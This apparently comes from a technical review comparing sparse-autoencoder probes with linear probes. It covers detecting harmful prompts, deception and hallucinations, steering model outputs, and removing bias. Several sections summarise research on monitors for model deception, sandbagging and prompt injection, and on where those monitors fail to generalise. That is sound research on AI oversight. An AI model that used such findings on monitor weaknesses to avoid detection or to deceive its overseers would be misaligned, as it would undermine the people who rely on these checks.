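4. Spurious patterns may have latents as good as those for the true signal, in which case a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the signal.

Better training might fix unclean latents and missing directions, and a user could remove latents that look like shortcuts. If harmful intent is too complex for a short list of latents to capture, the problem is more fundamental.

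One experiment would distinguish between most of these possibilities. It would fit the probe's weights on the original training data as before, but choose its latents by how well they work on part of the shifted data, and test on the rest. If a handful of latents then transferred as well as the linear probe, the dictionary contained the right concepts and the training data had led the probe to rely on shortcuts. If no handful worked, the experiment would then train a second probe on reconstructions of the shifted prompts. A high score would mean that the information is present but spread over many latents, and a low score would mean that the SAE has lost it.

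The existing reconstruction results do not settle this, because Smith and colleagues trained those probes on the original data. The loss of 0.048 could come from missing information, as they suggest, or from the probe learning a less general direction.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran a search of this kind using principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, instead of SAE latents. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to recognise deception in role-play scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. On reports about insider trading, an ordinary linear probe scored 0.706. When they used labelled examples from the test domain to choose about 15 of the top 100 components, the score on the remaining examples was 0.929.

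They then looked for a method that needs no examples from the new domain. They used a language model to describe each component, based on the training texts that scored highest and lowest on it, and to rate whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. Using only the 19 components with the best ratings raised the score from 0.706 to 0.881. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily gave no such improvement.

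So the inductive-bias argument can work when a person or a model picks the directions by their meaning. Smith and colleagues picked latents by how well they separated the training classes, which does not exclude shortcuts. But Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and one training set, and the gain was much smaller on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), where the score rose from 0.606 to 0.662. An obvious next step would be to repeat their procedure with SAE latents on the DeepMind data.

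In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a faulty dictionary. They used artificial data with known concepts and tested SAEs on combinations of concepts that had never occurred together in training. They then replaced the SAE's encoder, which computes the latents in one quick step, with a slower algorithm that searches for the best sparse description of each input separately. This algorithm recovered the concepts almost perfectly with the true dictionary, but less well with the SAE's dictionary, because many of the learned directions were substantially wrong.

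This supports the explanations based on unclean latents and missing directions, at least for data in which simple concepts exist by construction. It cannot show whether harmful intent is such a concept. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also argue that linear probes can fail on new combinations of concepts, because a boundary that is straight in concept space may be curved in activation space. The linear probe's score of 0.999 suggests that this was not a serious problem in the DeepMind test.

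Changing how the SAE learns has helped a little. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced 30% of the tokens in the SAE's training text with dots to break up the common word pairings that encourage absorption. On the eight covariate-shift tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, average performance rose by about 1.5 percentage points for a small Pythia model and 2.4 for Gemma-2-2B, but probes on raw activations still performed better. The dictionaries had only 4,096 latents, so results might differ for larger ones.

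### Holding out whole datasets

A broader test of harmful-prompt detection produced a less one-sided result. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, including jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, ordinary prompts and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Fomin trained each classifier on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every dataset.

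On Llama-3.1-8B, the raw-activation probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. When whole datasets were held out, its AUROC fell to 0.912, and an SAE probe scored 0.838. The raw activations came from layer 31 and the SAE latents from layer 27, but the difference in layers hardly affects the comparison, since a probe on raw activations from layer 27 was slightly more accurate than one on layer 31.

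The results behind this average varied by dataset. At a fixed cut-off, the SAE probe was more accurate on nine of the 17 held-out sets (Fomin merged two of the original 18), mostly by small margins, but much less accurate on a few others. On one large collection of prompt injections, it was right 26% of the time, compared with 63% for raw activations. On Gemma-3-27B, the SAE probe was more accurate overall (76.2% against 68.3%). A badly placed cut-off may account for some of that difference, because accuracy depends on the cut-off and the best raw probe on that model had an AUROC of 0.920.

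Fomin also measured how many latents were shortcuts. For each latent j, the retention score is

r_j = minᵢ (w_j without dataset i / w_j with all datasets)

where w_j is the latent's weight in the classifier. If a weight of 0.8 falls to 0.1 when one dataset is absent, the score is 0.125, and the latent's apparent value depended on that dataset. With a threshold of 0.5, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted latents on Llama were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 on Gemma. The count is sensitive to the threshold. It ranges from 14% to 56% as the threshold moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

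Latents also identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, compared with 86.4% for raw activations at the same layer. This is good evidence that an SAE can represent spurious patterns very clearly, but deleting the latents that represent them may not fix the probe. Removing the 14 shortcut latents on Llama changed the AUROC by only 0.001, because other latents carried similar information.

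The DeepMind training data had the same basic weakness, because its harmful prompts came from one dataset and its harmless prompts from another. Cleaning the format removes the obvious clues to a prompt's origin, but perhaps not all of them.

### Detecting deception

Smith and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also compared linear probes with SAE probes on deceptive behaviour and found that the linear probes did better. A later study found the two methods almost equal, mainly because neither transferred well.

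Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of lie. Both versions used layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B, and the SAE had about 131,000 latents. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression:

| What the model lies about | Raw activations | SAE latents |
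|---|---|---|
| Itself, on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Answers to questions on hazardous subjects | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Most of these scores are close to chance. The scores in the last row are below 0.5, so the probes tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. This suggests that the probes had learned a pattern in the training lies that was associated with honest answers in the new setting.

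Some of the information was present. When Moustafa and colleagues asked the model a follow-up question about its honesty and trained a probe on part of each test set, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 on raw activations and was nearly the same on SAE latents. They tested SAEs at only one layer and did no significance tests, so the small differences between activations and latents mean little. Which lies the probe is trained on seems to matter much more than whether it uses activations or latents.

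### Detecting hallucinations

The most favourable results for SAE monitors are in detecting hallucinations. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He et al., 2025) introduces RAGLens, which detects answers that contradict or go beyond the documents given to a model. RAGLens takes each latent's maximum activation over the answer and keeps the latents that carry the most information about whether the answer is hallucinated. For each of these latents, it learns a curve that converts the maximum activation into a contribution to the score, then adds the contributions.

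On the RAGTruth benchmark, RAGLens reached an AUROC of 0.841 with Llama2-7B, compared with 0.746 for the best existing method. With Llama2-13B, the scores were 0.896 and 0.850. Several of the existing methods used the model's internal states, but they also differed from RAGLens in pooling, selection and type of classifier, so the scores do not show how much of the gain came from using latents. Performance fell as Xiong and colleagues reduced the number of latents from 1,024 to one, but much more gradually than when they chose the latents at random.

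Sparsity itself seems to have reduced accuracy somewhat. In one comparison, values taken before the SAE's activation function, which sets most of them to zero, worked better than the final latent strengths on all three datasets. On one dataset, balanced accuracy was 0.69 with the earlier values and 0.56 with the final ones.

RAGLens also transferred unevenly. With Llama2-7B, a detector trained on the varied RAGTruth data scored 0.80 on AggreFact, a dataset of summaries. Training on AggreFact and testing on RAGTruth gave only 0.53. These tests did not include a raw-activation probe for comparison. Heindrich and colleagues compared sparse-autoencoder and raw-activation probes on detecting whether a question is answerable, and found that both transferred inconsistently.

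The readable latents did have a practical use. One responded to numbers and dates that the source documents did not support, so the detector could mark suspicious words as well as flag the whole answer. Xiong and colleagues asked Llama2-7B to revise its answers with this feedback. In a sample of 45, human judges found hallucinations in 71% of the original answers, 62% after a general warning and 56% after feedback that marked particular words. The sample is small, but a comparison of AUROCs would not show this kind of extra improvement.

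Detection alone may not require a complicated method. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) found that hallucinated and accurate answers differed mainly along one direction in three models of about 7 billion parameters. Plain logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more elaborate probes. They used controlled pairs of examples, which probably makes the signal easier to isolate than it would be in ordinary conversations.

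### False alarms and cost

A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable monitor. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a linear probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of falsification cases when the cut-off was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Even the 1% setting would produce 10,000 false alarms per million neutral turns. Smith and colleagues do not report a catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, so the practical difference between their probes could be larger or smaller than the AUROCs suggest.

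Linear probes also take very little computation to run. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding virtually no computation.

A sparse SAE probe need not take much more computation at that stage. Tillman and Mossing point out that a JumpReLU activation function lets a user compute each latent independently, so a probe on 20 latents takes roughly as much computation as 20 linear probes. Training the dictionary takes more. Theirs required 136 billion tokens of activations from the base model and another 7.7 billion from the chat model.

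## Steering a model's output

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, to make it write about a topic, adopt a tone or answer in another language. Each SAE latent has a description and a direction, so in principle a user can find a concept in the SAE's dictionary and amplify it without collecting examples.

### Editing one latent

The user picks a layer and a latent whose label matches the concept. At each token, the encoder converts the layer's activation into latent strengths, the user changes the chosen latent's strength, and the decoder converts the strengths back into an activation for the remaining layers. Clamping sets the latent's strength to a fixed value, while addition raises it by a fixed amount. If a latent has a strength of 3 and the user chooses 5, clamping gives 5 and addition gives 8. The two methods give the same result when the latent is inactive, as it is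 on most tokens.

The decoded activation lacks whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. This loss can be serious, as it was for GPT-4, so an edit that doesn't add the missing part back would damage the model even without any steering.

The solution is to put the error back. Write h for the activation and z for the list of latent strengths (x and f in the earlier equations), and let e be the reconstruction error. Then, before and after the edit,

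h = D z + c + e

h' = D z' + c + e

Subtracting the first line from the second gives

h' = h + D(z' − z)

Lamsiyah and colleagues call this an error-preserving edit. If the user changes only latent j, whose direction is d, the edit becomes h' = h + (z'ⱼ − zⱼ) d.

In the toy example from the first section, the activation was (3.1, 3.9), the "HTTP requests" latent had a strength of 4.98, and the reconstruction was (2.99, 3.98). Raising the "recipes" latent, whose direction is (−0.6, 0.8), from 0 to 5 adds 5 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−3, 4) to the activation, which becomes (0.1, 7.9). Decoding the edited latents without adding back the error would give (−0.01, 7.98). If the user changes nothing, the error-preserving edit returns exactly (3.1, 3.9), while plain decoding returns (2.99, 3.98).

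With addition, the user chooses z'ⱼ − zⱼ directly, so the encoder does not need to run. The SAE contributes only a direction, as difference-in-means does, which makes the two methods easy to compare.

The last choice is the steering strength. The output doesn't change if the strength is too low, and the model repeats itself or ignores the question if it is too high. The right value differs from latent to latent, so the user tries several on one set of prompts and measures the result on another.

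### How AxBench scores steering

Wu and colleagues tested steering as well as detection in AxBench, with a separate set of 500 concepts for each of four layers. For each concept, they sampled ten ordinary instructions, such as explaining natural selection, and generated responses of up to 128 tokens at 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five.

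A language model gave each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2: concept (does the response include the concept?), instruction (is it related to the request?) and fluency. The steering score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the score is zero, whereas an ordinary average of 2, 2 and 0 would be 1.33. This prevents a method from scoring well by ignoring the concept or by just repeating its name.

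In one example, the concept was positive sentiment and enjoyable experiences, and the instruction was to explain natural selection. The SAE-steered model declared natural selection "a resounding success" and described it as if it were a well-attended event. The judge rated the response 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.2. A prompted response that compared natural selection to a sculptor at work was rated 1, 2 and 2, for an overall score of 1.5.

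For the instruction rating, the judge was told to consider only whether the response was on topic, not whether it was informative, so a steered model could give a wrong answer and still get full marks.

### Prompting and fine-tuning did much better

These are the average scores over two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | How it changes the output | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction that another language model wrote | 0.894 |
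| LoReFT | Learns small edits to the activations | 0.741 |
| LoRA | Learns a small set of added weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for both detection and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | Adds the difference between two averages | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the direction of the latent with the matching label | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds the weights of a trained classifier | 0.098 |

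A response with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least five out of six SAE-steered responses failed completely on at least one of concept, instruction and fluency. Difference-in-means did better but also failed most of the time. Wu and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength always lowered the instruction rating, whatever the method, so stronger steering could not fix the problem.

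The larger model was better at following instructions but no easier to steer with an SAE. The average score for prompting rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE average stayed at about 0.17.

The SAE score of 0.165 comes from adding the chosen direction to the model's activations. When Wu and colleagues instead clamped the latents and kept the reconstruction error, the average score fell to 0.088. Keeping the error avoids one kind of damage, but the chosen direction or strength can still be poor.

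The linear probe, one of the best detectors in AxBench, was the worst steering method in the table. The best direction for recognising a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Suppose an activation has two entries, the first containing signal plus noise and the second containing only the same noise. A good classifier subtracts the second entry from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). Steering with these weights would raise the first entry but also lower the second, which the concept does not affect. Jørgensen and Hansen make a similar argument for steering with an SAE's decoder directions rather than its encoder weights.

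Poor labels caused most of the SAEs' trouble in the detection test, but they do not seem to explain the steering result. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, detection improved greatly but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. Choosing latents by what activates them evidently does not find the ones that steer well.

### Choosing latents by their effect

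Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, propose choosing latents by their effect on the output. They distinguish input latents, which respond to particular words in the text, from output latents, which make particular words more likely to come next.

To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction favours most. They get this list with the logit lens, a shortcut that applies the model's final step directly to the latent's direction. That step converts an activation into a score for every token. The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that are on the list.

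For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the latent and look at the listed token that now ranks highest. With r for that token's rank, p for its probability and V for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they compute

(1 − r/V) p

and subtract the value from before the edit. If amplifying a latent makes "hair" the likeliest next token, with a probability of 0.8, its output score is close to 0.8. The test requires no labelled data and takes about six seconds per latent on one graphics processor.

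One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeatedly produce "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength made the model continue "She saw" with a fluent description of a girl with messy hair. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in later layers, and few latents had both.

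Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents whose output scores were above a threshold. The table compares their results with the scores Wu and colleagues had reported.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
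| ReFT-r1, as reported in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered score is about three times AxBench's original SAE score, but the filter accounts for only part of the increase. At layer 31, three quarters of the increase was present without any filter. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain this unfiltered gain. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined the ratings in a different order, averaging each rating over the test responses before taking the harmonic mean.

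Scoring each response and then averaging the scores can give a very different result from averaging the ratings first. Suppose one response gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each response scores zero, so their average score is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, for a score of 1.2, even though neither response both expressed the concept and followed the instruction.

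Each AxBench concept is tied to one latent, so filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the SAE average. The filtered SAE average therefore covers only the remaining concepts, while the other methods' averages cover all 500. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, especially since the output score favours concepts that a few tokens can express. Users who want to steer with a removed concept still have no suitable latent.

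Even so, the effect of filtering seems real. At layer 20, the score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 within the same set-up. In a separate test, Arad and colleagues counted how often steered text contained any of a latent's 20 listed tokens. Raising the threshold increased the count, while removing the same number of latents at random did not. That test is less independent than AxBench, because the output score uses the same list of tokens.

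Later studies further complicate the choice of latents. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested latents that had already shown some effect on the output. In a 9B model, only 2.7% of those in layer 20 failed to respond within the range of strengths tested, compared with 46% in layer 36. So although later layers contain more output latents, many latents there need much stronger steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that using the latents most strongly associated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it. Other latents with directions close to a probe's can work about as well, possibly because feature splitting has spread one concept over several latents.

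### Readable latents are not much better for steering

A more interpretable dictionary might make it easier to choose latents. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 90 SAEs in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained five types of SAE at six levels of sparsity on each of three models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, with about 16,000 latents in every dictionary. They scored interpretability by how well the latents' automatic labels predicted which texts would activate them. They scored steering with AxBench's method, using 100 latents per SAE.

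They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. For every pair of SAEs, this measure checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better. Ignoring ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Across 4,005 pairs of SAEs, tau was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, with a tau of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. There was no clear relationship at an L0 of 320 or more.

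Wang and colleagues then proposed selecting latents by amplifying each one and measuring the change in the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens. Latents that cause a large change in either direction are candidates for steering. This method raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% compared with selection by Arad and colleagues' output score. Part of that gain may come from the last step, in which they tried several groups of candidates on the steering task and kept the best group for each SAE.

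Among the selected latents, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared, with a tau of about zero. This is a problem for SAE steering, whose original appeal was that a user could read the labels, choose the right latent and increase its activation. A good description of what activates a latent does little to predict how well it will steer, so the user still has to test its effect.

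### Better labels and more careful tuning

The most favourable result for SAEs comes from Jørgensen and Hansen, who used labelled data to find latents. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, through Gemma-2-9B and compared each latent's activity with users' tags for the posts. A latent counted as detecting a tag if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and seldom active in other posts. They discarded tags with too few posts and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag.

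For each match, they tried steering strengths from 100 to 575 on 20 instructions. They cross-validated by repeatedly choosing the strength on some instructions and scoring it on the rest. They clamped the latent at every token and kept the reconstruction error.

With tags from several forums, the SAE's steering score was about as high as the LoRA score from AxBench, but prompting still scored higher. The SAE scored nearly as high as prompting on the concept rating, so most of the gap must come from the other two ratings. When Jørgensen and Hansen amplified a "China" latent and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended sights in Beijing. This answer received full marks for concept and zero for instruction.

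Several differences make the comparison with LoRA weaker than it sounds:

- The concepts were easier. AxBench's concepts include vague labels such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", while the new ones were tags like "baseball" and "dinosaur". Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts. The LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts, and LoRA would probably have improved as well if the researchers had rerun it.
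- The pipeline chose concepts to suit the dictionary. Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for each of 500 given concepts, but Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the 50 tags that latents matched best. This may be why choosing latents with labelled examples worked here after failing in AxBench.
- There was more data for tuning. Each strength was chosen on about 15 instructions, compared with five in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing it separately for each concept, so the real difference is the amount of data and not individual tuning itself.
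- The SAE had help from labels. Anyone with tagged posts could also compute a difference-in-means direction or train a LoRA on them, and the study did not include either of these comparisons.

The new scoring procedure probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents, using the latents' labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents. The results were largely consistent with the low scores in AxBench. The method, which they developed on one layer and seven forums, also worked on another layer and on forums they had not used for tuning.

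The output-score filter made only a modest difference in their tests, which suggests that well-matched labels can produce much of the improvement that Arad and colleagues attributed to the filter. But they could not get the method to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with Llama Scope's SAEs.

They also found mistakes by the AxBench judge. When the concept was cavalry, it gave a concept rating of zero to a reply that mentioned horses in a sentence about a chicken. In a small trial, Danish students gave some higher ratings than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

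### Steering the language of a reply

Prompting does not always win. CLaS-Bench, a benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), measures whether a method can make Llama-3.1-8B reply in a chosen language while staying relevant to the question. Its score runs from 0 to 100 and is the harmonic mean of success on language and relevance. Lamsiyah and colleagues give these averages over 32 languages:

| Method | Score |
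|---|---|
| Difference-in-means on raw activations | 84.5 |
| Prompting in English | 67.7 |
| Prompting in the target language | 67.3 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference-in-means on SAE latents | 42.3 |

Steering beat prompting by about 17 points here, but the successful method did not use an SAE. A single direction may control the language of a reply more easily than many of AxBench's concepts, since language affects every word in a consistent way.

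The 42-point gap between the two difference-in-means methods does not isolate the effect of the SAE, because the raw-activation method used layer 20 and the SAE method used layer 25. SAEs were available for only five layers, so the raw-activation method also had more layers to choose from. Layer 20 was one of those five, so comparing both methods there would remove the difference in layers. The steering strength is also uncertain, because both reported scores use a strength of 5 but, according to the text of the original study, the SAE method peaked at 15. Missing reconstruction error does not explain the gap, because the SAE method added that error back.

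Even when steering with an SAE works, a better prompt may work just as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues (2026) amplified a group of sentiment latents in Gemma-2-2B to improve its classification of film reviews. With one prompt template, steering raised the F1 score from 45.3 to 82.5. With another, the model scored 86.4 without steering, and steering added only three points. Testing only the first template would have made the SAE look far more useful.

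### Side effects on other abilities

The toy example shows how steering can go wrong even with the right latent. Raising "recipes" to 5 changed the activation from (3.1, 3.9) to (0.1, 7.9). Running the encoder on this new activation gives a match of 6.3 for "recipes" but 7.9 for "Korean text", whose direction is (0, 1). The edit contributed 4 of that 7.9 because the two latents' directions overlap, and the existing HTTP request contributed the rest. Real models have many more dimensions and so less overlap, but they also have many more concepts that an edit can disturb.

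Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research, where it can test whether a latent's label is correct. Some of the damage in their examples is mild. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. In another case, the model was asked to work out a tip and filled its calculation with references to gold and silver medals.

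Steering can also be used to try to make a model safer by amplifying latents associated with refusal, so that it declines harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* and, according to Lamsiyah and colleagues, found that constant amplification can impair performance on unrelated tasks. A developer would therefore have to weigh the added refusals against a loss of quality for ordinary users. AxBench's ratings could miss much of that loss because they cover topic and fluency but not correctness. Similar trade-offs arise when researchers steer against social bias or suppress latents to remove knowledge.

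Steering only when necessary can limit the damage. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer systems that combine refusal steering with a gate that decides, for each input, whether to intervene. This can leave the activations unchanged when a request is harmless. But the gate is itself a detector, and it could improve steering along a direction from any source, not only an SAE. A fair test would use the same gate with an SAE latent and with a difference-in-means direction.

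## Removing bias, spurious cues and unwanted knowledge

Developers also edit latents to remove things from a model, such as a social bias, a misleading cue or dangerous knowledge. The simplest edit is ablation, which sets a latent's strength to zero and removes its contribution from the activation. A user who knows what to remove has other options, such as deleting words from the input, instructing the model to be fair, or erasing a direction from the activations. SAEs are most likely to help when those options require data the user cannot get.

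### A profession classifier that learned gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a deliberately flawed classifier and then repaired it with a method they call SHIFT. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled by profession and gender, and kept only male professors and female nurses for training. A classifier could therefore label every training example correctly from gender alone. They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

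SHIFT has four steps:

1. Find the latents that affect the classifier. The researchers trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. For each latent, they estimated how much the classifier's loss on the biased data would change if the latent's strength f dropped to zero. Testing every latent separately would take too long, so they used the approximation: change in loss ≈ (0 − f) × slope of the loss at f. If f is 4 and the loss falls by 0.3 per unit of strength, removing the latent should raise the loss by about 1.2. They refined this by combining the slopes at ten points between f and zero. Sixty-seven latents had a large enough effect to keep.
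2. Have a person judge each latent. The researchers read the texts that activated it most and checked which next-word predictions changed most without it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including latents that promote female-associated words in women's biographies.
3. Ablate the irrelevant latents.
4. Optionally, retrain the edited classifier on the same biased data, to recover any ability that the ablation damaged.

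The table gives percentages on the balanced test set. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so the ideal is 50. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy.

| Condition | Balanced data used? | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | No | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
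| Concept bottleneck probe | No | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT, ablation only | No | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | No | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Ablating 55 neurons | To choose neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Ablating 55 latents | To choose latents | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| New classifier | To train | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data. The gender score did not rise again, even though the retraining data still paired gender perfectly with profession.

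The two ablation rows near the bottom test whether SAEs and human judgement were necessary. For each, the researchers used the balanced data to find the 55 units with the most influence on gender accuracy. Neurons chosen this way did much worse than SHIFT. Latents matched SHIFT's overall accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower, perhaps because some latents that affect gender accuracy also carry information about profession. The researchers also tried to apply SHIFT to neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

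Later work has improved parts of the procedure. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy from replacing the general SAEs with ones specialised for the subject. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which performs about as well as SHIFT on three language models while using fewer latents and much less computing time.

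### When no balanced data exist

A user who has balanced data should train on them, as the last row of the table shows. SHIFT is for users without such data. Marks and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose classes come from different sources, so that every clue to the source is also a clue to the class. A more worrying case they raise is a model trained by rewarding answers people approve of. If approval and good behaviour always coincide in training, the labels don't determine whether the model learns to seek approval or to behave well.

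In comments on the DeepMind probing study, Marks describes the similar problem of separating a model's tendency to give the answer it believes from a tendency to give the answer its user believes. He argues that SHIFT's main achievement is removing a known cue without labelled data that isolate it. He is less sure that interpretability helps discover the cue. Another commenter doubts that the problem would arise in practice if developers put as much effort into creating data as they would into interpretability.

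The concept bottleneck probe in the table also works without balanced data. It represents each text by its similarity to each concept in a list and trains a classifier on those similarities. SHIFT did better, but the comparison covers one pair of professions and a tiny model.

### Deleting the gendered words

A much simpler method, deleting gendered words from the biased biographies before training an ordinary probe, also works on this task. In *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a probe trained this way was 92.7% accurate on unbiased data, compared with 89% for a probe trained on unbiased data from the start. This shows that the task is easy, but not that deletion beats SHIFT, because the figures come from one random seed and a different set-up from that of Marks and colleagues. Bias in Bios takes its gender labels from pronouns, so it is unsurprising that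 removing pronouns and similar words removes most of the gender cue.

Marks accepts that this weakens the evidence for SHIFT on harder problems, but maintains that the argument for using it where labels are missing still holds. Deletion works only if the user already knows about the cue, whereas someone reading the 67 latents might notice it there. The cue must also depend on a manageable list of words, which a model's tendency to flatter its user, for example, does not. A convincing test of SHIFT would use a cue that can't be reduced to such a list, and *SHIFT relies on token-level features* does not include one.

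### Erasing a direction

Linear concept erasure is the standard alternative when the user does have labels. The best-known version is LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes it as a formula that provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. In the simplest case, where the activation's entries are uncorrelated and vary equally, it amounts to

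x' = x − ((x − μ) · u) u

where μ is the average activation and u is the difference-in-means direction, scaled to length 1. The general version also corrects for scale and correlation.

Suppose an activation has two entries, the first for gender and the second for profession. Male professors are at (1, 1), female professors at (−1, 1), male nurses at (1, −1) and female nurses at (−1, −1). Across all four groups, men average (1, 0) and women average (−1, 0), so the gender direction u is (1, 0). Erasing u puts every professor at (0, 1) and every nurse at (0, −1), which removes gender and keeps profession.

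With only male professors and female nurses, the averages are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The difference between them now points equally along gender and profession, and erasing it moves both groups to (0, 0), which leaves a classifier nothing to learn from. This is why Marks and colleagues count linear erasure among the methods that need data in which the two concepts do not always occur together. However, a user who knows that the cue is gender could compute u from other text, such as sentences that differ only in "he" and "she". Marks and colleagues did not test this, and it would be a fairer comparison for SHIFT than any baseline in their table.

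Erasure has weaknesses even with good labels. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) uses LEACE to remove a document's source or language from its embedding, a vector that summarises the whole text. It finds larger gains when the unwanted concept lies along one of the directions in which the embeddings vary most. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that linear methods work less well on concepts that a model encodes nonlinearly. Thorough erasure may then require removing many dimensions, which can make the activations less useful for other purposes.

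*When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) also combines SAEs with erasure, for cases where the user has no labels for the unwanted concept. The method clusters the embeddings, in the hope that the clusters reflect that concept. It then picks the 32 SAE latents whose activity is most informative about a document's cluster and passes their directions to LEACE, which does the erasure. The study also tries two simpler sources for the directions, the clusters themselves and principal components.

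A user may want to remove a bias but keep related information. For example, a model may need to recognise that a text is about a woman without assuming that she is a nurse. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) tests whether this is possible in Gemma-2-9B, using names, professions and levels of education. Ablating selected latents reduced bias and left the model's ability to recognise demographic groups intact. LEACE, if applied to the same groups, is designed to prevent any linear classifier from recognising them at the layer where it is applied.

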